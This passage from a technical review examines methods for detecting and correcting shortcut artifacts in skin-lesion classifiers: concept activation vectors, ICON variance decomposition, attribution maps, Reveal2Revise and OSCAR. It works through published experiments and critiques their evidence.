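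That may be true, but the scores are weak evidence for it. Dermatologists treat irregular streaks as a sign of melanoma because the two occur together, so melanoma is more common in images with irregular streaks. A network that ignored streaks and recognised melanomas in some other way, even by detecting rulers, could produce the same pattern of scores.

An auditor can reduce the problem by balancing the diagnoses in the two groups, or by taking both groups from one diagnosis, such as nevi with and without ink. Other differences may remain, since doctors probably put ink on the nevi that look most like melanomas. Pairs of images of the same lesion, with and without the artifact, remove these differences too, because everything except the artifact cancels out when the auditor subtracts one set of activations from the other. But an auditor who has such pairs can test the classifier more directly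 than with a CAV by comparing its outputs on them.

### Pattern-based CAVs

The two-activation example used a difference of means, while Kim and colleagues used the weights of a linear classifier. The two can point in quite different directions, because the weights that best separate the groups also depend on variation unrelated to the concept.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) analyses a case with two activations in which the concept shifts the data horizontally and unrelated variation scatters it along a diagonal. Giving some weight to the vertical activation cancels part of the scatter, which helps the classifier separate the groups. If the scatter lies at 45 degrees and there is little other noise, the paper's formula puts the classifier's direction about 45 degrees from the concept's true direction. Units also matter, because multiplying one activation by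 1,000 makes the concept's effect on it 1,000 times larger but the classifier's weight for it 1,000 times smaller.

Their alternative, the pattern-based CAV, reverses the regression. A classifier predicts the label from the activations, while the pattern-based method predicts each activation from the label. If *t* is 1 for images with the concept and 0 for the others, the result is:

*v* = cov(*a*, *t*) / var(*t*) = average(*a* with the concept) − average(*a* without it)

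Variation that is unrelated to the label averages out, leaving the difference of means.

To test this, the researchers put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained several networks. They obtained the true direction from pairs of images with and without the timestamp. In VGG16, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than the classifier-based ones at all 13 convolutional layers, even though the classifier-based ones detected the timestamp more accurately. A classifier's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its weights match the true direction.

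The more accurate direction also worked better for repairing the model. The researchers retrained VGG16 with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV. In the original network, 62% of the relevance in the attribution maps lay on the timestamp. The pattern-based CAV reduced this to 26%, while the best of four classifier-based CAVs reduced it only to 54%. Accuracy on images without timestamps fell from 82% to 80%.

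Pattern-based CAVs correct for unrelated variation, but not for a feature correlated with the artifact. In the invented model, (0.6, 1) is a pattern-based CAV, and it causes the false alarm. The researchers left the separation of correlated concepts to future work. In their small TCAV experiment, the pattern-based CAV correctly showed no sensitivity, but they took all the concept examples from one class, so the class could not be correlated with the concept.

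A classifier-based CAV does better in the invented model as it stands. Activation 2 identifies the artifact perfectly, so the classifier uses only that activation, and its direction is (0, 1). But if random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 affects activation 2, the lesion signal also helps predict whether the artifact is present. A standard least-squares classifier then gives the lesion signal weight, and the derivative is again about 0.51.

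*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) instead adjusts the directions of correlated concepts after training to bring them closer to perpendicular. But perpendicular directions are not necessarily correct. In the invented model, the difference of means between melanomas and benign lesions is (1, 0.6). If an auditor kept that direction fixed and made the artifact direction perpendicular to it, the result would be (−0.6, 1), which gives a derivative of −0.51 and is still a false alarm, but with the opposite sign.

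### Layers that disagree and concepts that overlap

An auditor must also choose a layer, and the choice can change the answer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, examined when two CAVs for one concept, *v*₁ in an earlier layer and *v*₂ in a later one, have the same effect on the network. If *f* is the part of the network between the two layers, this requires, for every image:

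*f*(*a*₁ + *v*₁) = *f*(*a*₁) + *v*₂

They proved that this is possible only if *f* is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats exactly along *v*₁, which is unlikely in a trained network. TCAV scores from different layers therefore measure sensitivity to somewhat different versions of a concept.

The researchers rated how well the layers' scores agreed, from 0 when they split evenly around the neutral value to 1 when they all fell on the same side. The average rating was 0.868 for a network trained on ordinary photographs and 0.841 for networks trained on artificial images of coloured shapes. Most layers agreed, but 14% of the ratings for the photographs and 23% of those for the shapes were 0.5 or lower. Conflicts occurred even where probes detected the concept with over 93% accuracy in every layer.

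The artificial images also let the researchers control which concepts occurred together. They made one dataset in which only triangles were red, and trained a network to detect striped triangles. Red had a high TCAV score, although colour was irrelevant to the task. When colours and shapes were independent, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers. The researchers attributed the high score for red to overlap between the red and triangle CAVs, because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. That result shows that the network did not need red to recognise them, but the researchers would have had to recolour the triangles and measure the logit to show that red had no effect on it.

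The researchers then ran a concept test on skin lesions, using a ResNet50 they had trained on ISIC 2019 to an AUC of 0.91. The concept images came from Derm7pt, with 70 images per concept and 30 sets of comparison images. They labelled rulers, dark corners and rectangular dark borders by hand. Probes detected these artifacts with 80% to 90% accuracy.

The scores for rulers implied at one layer that rulers raised the melanoma score and at a later layer that they lowered it, although the accuracies of the two probes differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers had no images in which they had added or removed a ruler, so they could not tell which result was correct. The evidence that the model relied on dark corners was weak because the scores for them varied widely between runs.

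*GCAV* (2025) proposes a single global CAV for each concept and reports scores that vary less between layers than standard TCAV scores. More consistent scores would make an audit easier to interpret, but a correlation in the audit set could still produce the same false alarm in every layer.

For the clinical concepts, Nicolson and colleagues' probes were only 50% to 65% accurate with random comparison images. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the researchers used comparison images in which experts had marked the feature as absent. But the CAVs for opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were then often more similar to each other than to the CAV for any other concept. The opposite features shared a comparison set, so both CAVs may have reflected how that set differed from other images. The researchers concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could give meaningful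 scores, even though many of the scores were consistent across layers and agreed with medical knowledge. This is another reason to doubt that the agreement Lucieri and colleagues found shows how their network worked.

Position can also affect a CAV. The CAV for dark borders depended mostly on the top of the image, probably because the borders in the examples tended to be there. Randomly flipping the example images improved the probes' accuracy for all three artifacts. An auditor can easily do the same for dark corners or rulers.

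### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Probes and CAVs examine one concept at a time, so correlations between that concept and other features of the image can distort their results. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) analyses all the labelled concepts and the diagnosis together. Its method uses two steps to divide the variance of a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the diagnosis and an unexplained remainder.

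The first step uses partial least squares, a statistical method for finding combinations of two sets of variables that vary together. One set is the layer's activations, *H*. The other is a table, *C*, with a column for each concept and for the diagnosis. The method chooses weights *u* for the activations and *w* for the columns of the table, each of length 1, so as to maximise:

Cov(*Hu*, *Cw*)

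This produces a pair of scores for each image, one from its activations and one from its labels. The method then subtracts what the pair accounts for and finds another, stopping when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance between activations and labels. The activation scores from different pairs are uncorrelated, so the variances they account for can be added.

In the second step, the method divides each pair's variance among the original concepts. It ranks them by their weights in the pair and enters them into a regression one at a time, strongest first. Each concept receives credit only for variance that the stronger ones have not already explained. The share of concept *k* is the sum over all pairs *i*:

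share of *k* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ‖γ<sub>*i*</sub>‖² Δ*SS*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub> / Var(*H*)

Δ*SS*<sub>*i*,*k*</sub> is the extra variance that concept *k* explains in the activation score of pair *i*, ‖γ<sub>*i*</sub>‖² converts this to variance in the whole layer, and Var(*H*) is the layer's total variance. The shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

ICON avoids the false alarm in the invented model. The output matches the diagnosis exactly, so the diagnosis enters first and explains all of the output, leaving 0 for the artifact. A linear probe would do worse, because it could predict from the output alone whether the artifact was present, with 80% accuracy.

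Rane and colleagues acknowledge that assigning shared variance to the strongest concept is a convention, because the data cannot establish which of two correlated concepts is responsible for it. They chose the rule to reduce false alarms, but it can make a shortcut look smaller than it is. Suppose the invented model adds the two activations, with very slightly more weight on the lesion signal. Adding the artifact to an image would then raise the output almost as much as changing a benign lesion to a melanoma. On the same 200 images, however, ICON would attribute about 80% of the variance to the diagnosis and about 20% to the artifact. If the auditor balanced the images, each would receive about half, so a balanced audit set is useful for ICON too.

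### ICON on simulated images

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images made of coloured shapes, for which they knew the cause of every feature. They defined 100 concepts, 15 of which affected the images. The correct share for each of the other 85 was therefore zero, although 60 of them were correlated with concepts that did affect the images. The researchers trained 90 networks under six sets of conditions and calculated the correct shares by intervening on each concept in the simulation. They then gave every method the same 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

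They compared ICON with seven baselines: linear probes, classifier-based CAVs, pattern-based CAVs and four statistical measures of a variable's importance in a regression. They measured error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the correct and estimated shares, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means complete disagreement.

| Layer | ICON's error | Best baseline's error |
|---|---|---|
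| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Most of the baselines' error in the two hidden layers came from misestimating the shortcuts' importance and from assigning importance to concepts that were merely correlated with others. As those correlations rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes gave to irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold, while ICON's barely changed. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled images. The best baseline in the layer before the output was partial *R*², the drop in explained variance when a regression leaves out one concept, and it needed about 5,000 images to match ICON.

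The comparison favours ICON because the correct answer was defined as each concept's share of the layer's variance, which is what ICON estimates. Probe accuracies and TCAV scores measure other things, and Rane and colleagues note that this difference in scale causes some of the error for probes and CAVs. ICON's advantage was in describing what the hidden layers contained. At the output, the layer that matters most for reliance, partial *R*² did slightly better than ICON.

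### A planted microscope lens in ISIC 2019

For a test on skin images, the researchers removed 795 ISIC 2019 images that already showed a microscope lens, which left 24,536. They made ten versions of this dataset, adding an artificial lens to 0%, 10%, and so on up to 90% of the melanoma images, and trained a VGG16 network on each. They gave ICON labels for nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes.

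The researchers checked independently that the networks had learned to use the lens. They compared each network's accuracy on test images with lenses, at the rate used in its training, to its accuracy on the same images without lenses. The difference rose from 0.2 percentage points at a 10% rate to 7.0 points at 90%. These numbers understate the effect on melanoma, because the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rates of all nine classes, and only the melanoma images differed between the two test sets. A 7.0-point change in the average therefore means that the detection rate for melanoma changed by about 63 points.

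The audit used the same set of images for all ten networks, and 10% of the melanomas in it had a lens. At the output, ICON's share for the lens rose from about 0% for the clean network to 43% for the network with the highest rate. These are shares of the variance that the 18 labelled concepts and classes explained together, not of all the variance.

ICON also showed that both the clean network and the one trained at a 40% rate encoded the lens in their early layers, as expected of any visible object. In the clean network, this encoding had faded by the last few layers, while in the other it remained strong up to the output. Probes and CAVs showed only slight and inconsistent differences between the two networks.

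The researchers also ran two tests for false alarms. They audited the clean network for the lens, and audited the network trained at the 40% rate for a timestamp that no training image contained. In both cases they made the irrelevant artifact increasingly correlated with something the network did use.

| | Lens in the clean network | Timestamp in the 40% network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated with | Melanoma, from 0.30 to 0.94 | The lens, from 0.32 to 0.95 |
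| Expected share | 0% | 0% |
| ICON | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Linear probe | Up to 12%, rising with the correlation | Rises with the correlation |
| Pattern-based CAV | High and erratic | About 9% |
| Classifier-based CAV | High and erratic | Between 0.5% and 11% |

The expected share of 0% is an assumption, because a network may react to an unfamiliar object, as in the dark corner experiments. Rane and colleagues could have tested this by comparing the clean network's logits with and without the lens. At a correlation of 0.94, ICON would also attribute to melanoma nearly everything that melanoma and the lens both explain, so a small share for the lens is unsurprising. The result at a correlation of 0.30 is more informative, because melanoma and the lens overlap much less and the lens's share was still under 1%.

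The experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers trained one network at each rate, so they could not measure how much ICON's share varies between training runs. The lens and timestamp labels were exact because the researchers inserted the objects themselves, but labels for natural artifacts are less reliable. They took those labels from Pahde and colleagues, who marked only 260 images as having rulers and put rulers with a piano-like pattern in a separate category. Wegley and colleagues found rulers in over 13 times as many images. Unless the separate category covers most of the difference, ICON treated many images with rulers as having none, and its results for rulers may be too low.

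### What ICON leaves unexplained

ICON analyses existing images without changing them, so its evidence is observational. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with a separate test, and they did this for a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans. The network's accuracy was 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Sex had the largest share at the output in ICON's analysis. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's result. For a skin classifier, edited or photographed image pairs could provide the separate test.

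ICON also assumes that a network encodes each concept linearly. If the activations represent dark corners in a more complicated way, ICON will underestimate their share and count the rest as unexplained. In the skin lesion networks, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. At the output, it was about 55% for the clean network and 42% for the one trained at the 40% rate.

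Some of that remainder may come from concepts that nobody labelled, but ICON cannot distinguish these from concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly. If the remainder is large, the auditor's list of artifacts may be incomplete, but the auditor cannot tell from the remainder which ones are missing.

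## Attribution maps and the search for an unnamed artifact

ICON cannot identify artifacts that are missing from an auditor's list. An attribution map scores every pixel, so it can highlight an object that nobody had thought to test, although someone still has to notice the object in the map.

### How the maps assign scores

The simplest method multiplies the value of each pixel, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, by the gradient, which is how fast the logit *z* changes with that pixel:

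*R*<sub>*i*</sub> = *x*<sub>*i*</sub> · ∂*z*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub>

Suppose a model has the logit *z* = 2*x*₁ + 1.5*x*₂ − 0.5, where *x*₁ is the darkness of the lesion and *x*₂ is the amount of ink. If *x*₁ is 0.5 and *x*₂ is 0.8, the attribution scores are 1.0 for the lesion and 1.2 for the ink. Removing the ink would lower the logit by 1.2, so the ink's score is correct.

Real networks are not linear, though, and a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose instead that ink raises the logit by four times its amount up to 0.5, and any further ink adds nothing. When the amount is 0.8, slightly more or less ink makes no difference, so the gradient and the score are both 0. Removing all the ink would still lower the logit by 2, so the map would not show the shortcut.

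Multiplying by the pixel value causes a separate problem with dark corners. In software that stores black as 0, a black pixel always scores 0, however much the network relies on it. Many programs first subtract the dataset's average colour, so pixels of that colour score 0 instead.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel (a feature detector applied across the whole image) has a coarse grid of activations, *A*<sub>*k*</sub>. The method averages the gradient over the grid to get a weight for each channel, adds up the weighted channels and replaces negative totals with 0:

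*w*<sub>*k*</sub> = average over the grid of ∂*z*/∂*A*<sub>*k*</sub>

map = max(0, Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*k*</sub>*A*<sub>*k*</sub>)

In a ResNet50 with 224 by 224 pixel images, the grid is 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. That is too coarse to separate a thin ink line from the edge of a lesion beside it. Replacing negative totals with 0 also hides evidence against a diagnosis. If coloured patches lower the melanoma score, they don't appear on the melanoma map, and the auditor has to compute the nevus map to see them.

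Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and passes it backwards through the network. Each neuron *j* divides the relevance it has received among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

*R*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [*a*<sub>*i*</sub>*w*<sub>*ij*</sub> / Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *a*<sub>*h*</sub>*w*<sub>*hj*</sub>] *R*<sub>*j*</sub>

Here *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the activation of neuron *i* and *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the weight of its connection to neuron *j*. The method scores the neurons in every layer as well as the pixels, which makes it useful in searches for unnamed artifacts.

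All three methods show which part of an image matters to the network, but not which property of that part. If a map highlights an ink line beside a nevus, the network may have responded to the line's violet colour, its sharp edges or the way it interrupts the outline of the lesion. An auditor would have to recolour or soften the line to find out. The highlighted region may also not match the object. Pahde and colleagues added a black circle, like the rim of a microscope's view, to melanoma images and found that the networks responded only to its border.

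Blur, colour and lighting are harder still to find, because they have no particular location. If a clinic's camera gives every photograph a blue tint, the tint affects every pixel. A network that relies on the tint may respond to it most strongly on the lesion, and its attribution map would then look like that of a network that uses the lesion properly.

### Measuring scores on ink

Most people read attribution maps one image at a time, which makes the result depend on the reader. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Global Saliency*, turned the maps into a measurement by averaging the scores over all the inked pixels in an image and comparing the averages across a dataset. If *A* is the set of inked pixels, the ink saliency of an image is:

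*m* = (1/|*A*|) Σ<sub>*i* in *A*</sub> *R*<sub>*i*</sub>

The researchers had 12,563 clinical photographs with diagnoses confirmed by pathology. Doctors had used ink to mark where to take a biopsy, and a segmentation network found more than 100 inked pixels in 8,319 of the images (66%). The researchers judged by eye that the network did as well as a person on 95% of images, but they had no hand-drawn masks to check it against. Ink appeared in 58% of melanoma images, and the rate across diagnoses ranged from 48% for nevi to 76% for actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage).

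The researchers trained one network on this baseline dataset, a second on a balanced selection in which about 66% of the images in every class had ink, and a third on inked images only. They then tested whether ink saliency followed the differences in the training data. Ink saliency varied more between diagnoses in the baseline network than in the balanced one (variance of 0.007 against 0.003), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33).

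They also tested whether ink saliency predicted errors, using a baseline dataset enlarged by 8,000 images. They measured accuracy on the images with the least ink saliency, then remeasured it as they added images with progressively more. Accuracy rose for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a benign, often pigmented growth), with a rank correlation of 0.81, and fell for all other diagnoses, with a rank correlation of −0.89. One would expect this pattern if ink pushed the network towards those two diagnoses. The p-values, both below 0.0001, overstate the evidence because each group of images contained all the previous ones.

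Unless the extra images changed how often ink appeared with each diagnosis, the correlation between ink and diagnosis does not explain this pattern. In the original baseline dataset, ink was less common with melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (58% each) than in the dataset as a whole, so a network that had learned only the correlation should have treated ink as slight evidence against them. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink looks like the pigment in these lesions, but they had not yet tested this explanation.

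The choice of map changed the results. Besides Grad-CAM, the researchers used a competitive version of gradient times input, which keeps a pixel's score for a diagnosis only if the pixel counts more for that diagnosis than for the others. They summarised each map by the average score on the ink and by the share of the highest-scoring 2% of pixels that lay on ink. Across all diagnoses, the average of the competitive scores did not predict errors, and neither did one of the two Grad-CAM summaries. The top-2% summary of the competitive scores predicted errors best but did not reflect the differences between the training sets. Combining all diagnoses may have caused some of these failures, since higher ink saliency was associated with higher accuracy for some diagnoses and lower accuracy for others.

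The study's strongest evidence that the baseline network relied on ink came from editing the images. Pfau and colleagues replaced every pixel without ink with the image's average colour, which removed the lesion and surrounding skin. The baseline network's prediction stayed the same for 52% of the images. A network trained on such blanked images was only 28% accurate, no better than always choosing the most common diagnosis, so ink alone carries almost no diagnostic information. The balanced network switched to the catch-all class "Other" for 79% of the images, which is a more sensible response to a picture without a lesion.

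The 52% is not a direct estimate of how many diagnoses depended on ink, because some predictions would match by coincidence if the baseline network tended to give the same diagnosis for strange images. The contrast with the balanced network is more convincing, because the two networks had the same design and similar overall performance (average AUCs of 0.757 and 0.746).

### Looking for odd explanations

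Pfau and colleagues knew they were looking for ink and had a mask for it. When nobody has named the artifact, an auditor can look for images that the network processes unusually, or for neurons that respond to something unusual. Pahde and colleagues describe both searches in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*.

The auditor first selects images from one class, such as melanoma, because otherwise the search would mostly rediscover the different diagnoses. LRP then scores the relevance of each neuron in a chosen layer for each image, producing a table with a row per image and a column per neuron. The auditor can compare rows to find images the network treats alike, or columns to find neurons it uses in similar ways. Either way, the auditor computes the distance between every pair, plots the results in two dimensions and examines the small groups that lie apart from the rest. The search by images is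 called SpRAy and also works on the pixel maps.

Pahde and colleagues tried these searches on a ResNet50 trained on ISIC 2019. Grouping the pixel maps of melanoma images revealed a cluster with black circles around the lesion. It did not reveal rulers, because they appear in different places and so their maps have few pixels in common. Grouping the relevances of neurons in a later layer revealed both artifacts. The search by neurons found neurons that responded to rulers, white hairs and a bluish tint. For nevi, it found neurons that responded to coloured patches. For benign keratoses, it found neurons that responded to reflections, as well as the same ruler neurons that the network used for melanoma.

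An artifact can also be too common to look odd. In a test with a network for heart recordings, the researchers planted noise in half of the examples of one condition. The noisy recordings formed an ordinary-looking cluster in the middle of the plot. To find such cases, the researchers used another method, which divides a class into a few typical patterns of relevance. One of these patterns consisted of the noisy recordings.

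On the skin images, the same method produced a group of nevi in which the network relied on red skin. Red skin might be a feature of certain patients, a sign of irritation or an effect of lighting. The bluish tint is also ambiguous, because a blue-white veil is a recognised sign of melanoma. Vision-language models can suggest names for such groups, but a dermatologist has to decide whether the feature is part of the disease.

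The researchers found every artifact they set out to find. But they knew what the images contained and which artifacts they had planted, so their success does not show how often an auditor without that knowledge would find the same artifacts. They also did not count the unusual groups that turned out to be harmless, and without that count an auditor cannot estimate the false alarm rate.

### Following a black circle from discovery to repair

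The searches are the first step of Reveal2Revise, a procedure that then models the artifact, corrects the network and tests it again. The planted black circle is the best example, because Pahde and colleagues had exact labels for it. They added it to 20% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained a ResNet50. The network was 87% accurate on clean test images and 28% accurate when every test image had the circle. Its false alarm rate for melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. The network clearly relied on the circle, which may also hide part of the image, but that would not make the network put nearly every image in one class.

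The image search produced a cluster of melanomas with the circle, and a second cluster with a different kind of black circle that the researchers had not planted. The neuron search found a large group of neurons that responded to the black border.

An auditor would then train a CAV on the suspicious images and use it to rank the rest. On new images, the CAV from the third of the network's four blocks gave images with the circle a higher score than images without it 98% of the time. Its average precision, which measures how free the top of the ranking is from clean images, was 0.86. The best single neuron in the same block reached only 76% and 0.26, so the network had spread its representation of the circle over many neurons. These CAVs were apparently trained on complete labels, and one trained on a few suspicious images would probably do worse at first.

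The same ranking exposed errors in the existing labels for natural artifacts. The images that ranked near the top for rulers but had no ruler label did contain rulers. One of the highest-scoring images without an ink label had a barely visible mark.

To locate the circle in each image, the researchers then multiplied the activations by the CAV, neuron by neuron, and used LRP to trace the result back to the pixels. Depending on the layer, 40% to 55% of the relevance fell on the circle. When they converted the maps into masks, the overlap with the true mask was only 4% to 16% of the total area the two covered together, because the networks did not use the black area beyond the border. An auditor who used such a mask to erase the artifact would leave most of it in place.

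Finally, the researchers retrained the network in several ways. One method penalised the output's sensitivity to pixels inside the artifact's mask, and another penalised its sensitivity along the CAV. They repeated the experiment with VGG16 and with a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | Correction | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with the circle on every image | Relevance on the circle |
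|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | None | 87% | 28% | 55% |
| ResNet50 | Pixel penalty | 84% | 51% | 53% |
| ResNet50 | CAV penalty | 86% | 76% | 42% |
| VGG16 | None | 85% | 25% | 45% |
| VGG16 | Pixel penalty | 82% | 73% | 5% |
| VGG16 | CAV penalty | 82% | 64% | 28% |
| Vision transformer | None | 81% | 27% | 16% |
| Vision transformer | Pixel penalty | 77% | 59% | 7% |
| Vision transformer | CAV penalty | 81% | 31% | 14% |

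The maps are a poor guide to how well the corrections worked. In ResNet50, the pixel penalty improved accuracy on images with the circle by 23 percentage points, while the relevance on the circle barely changed. In VGG16, it improved accuracy by 48 points and the relevance on the circle almost disappeared. The uncorrected transformer placed only 16% of its relevance on the circle, far less than the other two models, but failed just as badly when the circle appeared.

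Sensitivity along the CAV can also mislead. In the transformer, the CAV penalty reduced this sensitivity from 1.47 to 0.00, which would look like a complete repair, but accuracy on images with the circle rose only from 27% to 31%. The network presumably kept information about the circle in other directions.

The researchers also tried subtracting the CAV direction from the activations without retraining. In VGG16, this reduced accuracy on clean images from 85% to 42%, because the direction overlapped with features that the network needed. When they applied the subtraction only to images that seemed to contain the circle, accuracy was 84% on clean images and 59% on images with the circle.

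### What people see when they don't know the artifact

Pahde and colleagues searched for artifacts they knew about, whereas Adebayo and colleagues designed their study around an auditor who does not know the artifact. They used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

To establish reliance independently of any explanation, they added the artifact to images that a network had not assigned to that class and counted how many switched to that class. They treated the network as relying on the artifact if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every class and all three artifacts. These thresholds exclude the intermediate cases that an auditor is likely to meet, but they make the correct answer clear.

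The researchers tested four kinds of attribution map, TCAV, and influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. For a network that relied on the tag, the ideal attribution map would show relevance only on the tag. They measured how closely each map resembled this ideal with the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical. They did the same for a clean network shown the same tagged images, for which a good map should not resemble the ideal.

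| Method | Hands, network relies on the tag | Hands, clean network | Dogs, network relies on the tag | Dogs, clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With the dog photographs, the maps differed little between the two kinds of network, and the gradient maps highlighted the tag slightly more when the network ignored it. Guided backpropagation gave the best results for networks that relied on the tag, but it was also the most likely to give a false alarm. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted could not safely conclude that the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

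TCAV did better on false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, and did not flag them in clean networks. It missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores of clean and artifact-trained networks were too similar to suggest a hidden artifact.

Influence functions worked only if the researchers chose a test image with the artifact. More of the influential training images then contained it. Those images also tended to belong to the correct class, which could reassure an auditor about a network that relied on the artifact.

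To simulate an auditor who does not know the artifact, the researchers compared the maps of the two kinds of network on images without it. For the hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39. This is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the maps did differ, yet the researchers concluded that the maps gave no usable warning. To judge whether such a difference is alarming, an auditor would need to know how much the maps of two clean networks differ, and the score does not take that into account.

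The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog breed classifier. They warned some of these people that the classifier might rely on an artifact. When people saw no explanation, the median rating for a network that relied on one was 4. Among unwarned people, all three types of explanation lowered this rating to 3, which is hesitation rather than rejection, and influence functions also lowered the rating of the clean network to 3. Only warned people who saw TCAV scores rejected the network that relied on an artifact, with a median rating of 2.

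This is good evidence that ordinary users will miss an unnamed artifact when they look at a few explanations. It is weaker evidence about a specialist who groups thousands of explanations by computer, as in Reveal2Revise, because the study did not include such a search. A dermatologist might also recognise an odd highlight in a skin image more easily than the participants did in a photograph of a dog.

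### A classifier in place of the human reader

An explanation may contain evidence of an artifact that people cannot see. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) separated whether the evidence is present from whether people can see it by training a classifier to read the explanations. They also criticised the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. In their own test with simple shapes, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and ideal maps scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had estimated a similarity close to 0 for random images, so the score probably depends a great deal on how the software prepares the maps.

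For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe and noise across the image), Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier to predict which kind of network a single explanation came from. They then tested the classifier on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. The classifier's accuracy on these is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

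The scores were above 0.5 for every type of explanation. On a dataset of flat shapes, attribution maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and influential training images between 0.80 and 0.89. On a dataset of three-dimensional shapes, attribution maps scored between 0.99 and 1.00, and influential training images between 0.68 and 0.87. Concept-based explanations scored between 0.57 and 0.74 across the two datasets.

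Most surprisingly, on the three-dimensional shapes, the classifier identified the type of network at least 98% of the time from attribution maps of images that neither contained the artifact nor belonged to the class it went with. People could see nothing unusual in these maps. On the flat shapes, the classifier was right 59% to 69% of the time.

The paper's title refers to unknown correlations, but the classifier learned from 140 networks with known answers, and the researchers trained a new classifier for each artifact. An auditor could do this only after identifying the artifact. The networks that relied on the artifact were also trained on different images from the clean networks, so the classifier may have detected traces of the training data rather than reliance on the artifact. Training the classifier on several planted artifacts and then testing it on one absent from its training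 would be more useful to auditors.

The two studies are compatible because a trained classifier can detect evidence that people miss. A practical method for extracting that evidence would have to work without examples of the artifact.

### Comparing maps from three models

Sometimes an auditor knows which attribute a shortcut is associated with but not how the shortcut appears in the image. For example, a network can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but radiologists generally cannot say which pixels reveal it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, a method for this situation. It compares the model under audit with two others, one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute.

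For each model, OSCAR computes attribution maps for all the test images, divides them into regions and ranks the regions by their average score. The median rank of each region across the images forms a profile, *P*. If the audited model uses a shortcut connected with sex, its profile should resemble that of the sex model more than the task alone would explain. OSCAR therefore predicts both profiles from the balanced model's profile by linear regression, and correlates what is left over:

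ρ = corr(*P*<sub>audited</sub> − *P̂*<sub>audited</sub>, *P*<sub>attribute</sub> − *P̂*<sub>attribute</sub>)

Here *P̂* is the profile that the regression predicts.

The researchers tested this on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. For the faces, the task was to recognise blond hair, and in the most biased set, 4,975 of 5,000 blond people were women and 4,975 of 5,000 others were men. The correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet50, 0.91 for a similarly biased chest X-ray model and 0.89 for the brain scans. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

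Linear probes did not detect this change. They predicted gender from the face models' activations with an AUC of 0.98 for the most biased data and 0.97 for the balanced data. The models still encoded gender after they had largely stopped relying on it.

OSCAR also scores each region by its contribution to the correlation. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the suspicious regions in the ResNet50 for faces, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%. Applying the same adjustments at random locations left it at 21% on average, so the improvement depended on which regions were adjusted. For chest X-rays, the improvement was small in one network, from 26% to 30%, and absent in another. The researchers think the signs of sex are spread across the whole image, which would leave no small region to suppress.

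An auditor of skin lesion classifiers could use the clinic as the attribute, since a network may recognise a clinic by something that nobody has listed. OSCAR relies on a given region showing the same thing in every image, so it would suit dark corners, which are always in the same place, but not rulers or ink. The p-values make chance agreement look less likely than it is, because the researchers obtained them by shuffling the regions as if these were independent, whereas Grad-CAM's coarse grid gives neighbouring regions similar scores.

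### Training a model to produce better maps

Once maps have revealed a shortcut, developers can train the network to produce maps that highlight the lesion instead. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether a network that learns to produce such maps also changes its behaviour. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and trained networks to name the garment. They made one of three shortcuts likely for each garment: a coloured patch in the corner, a particular type of background or a colour cast over the whole image. The patch imitates the markers and dark borders in skin images.

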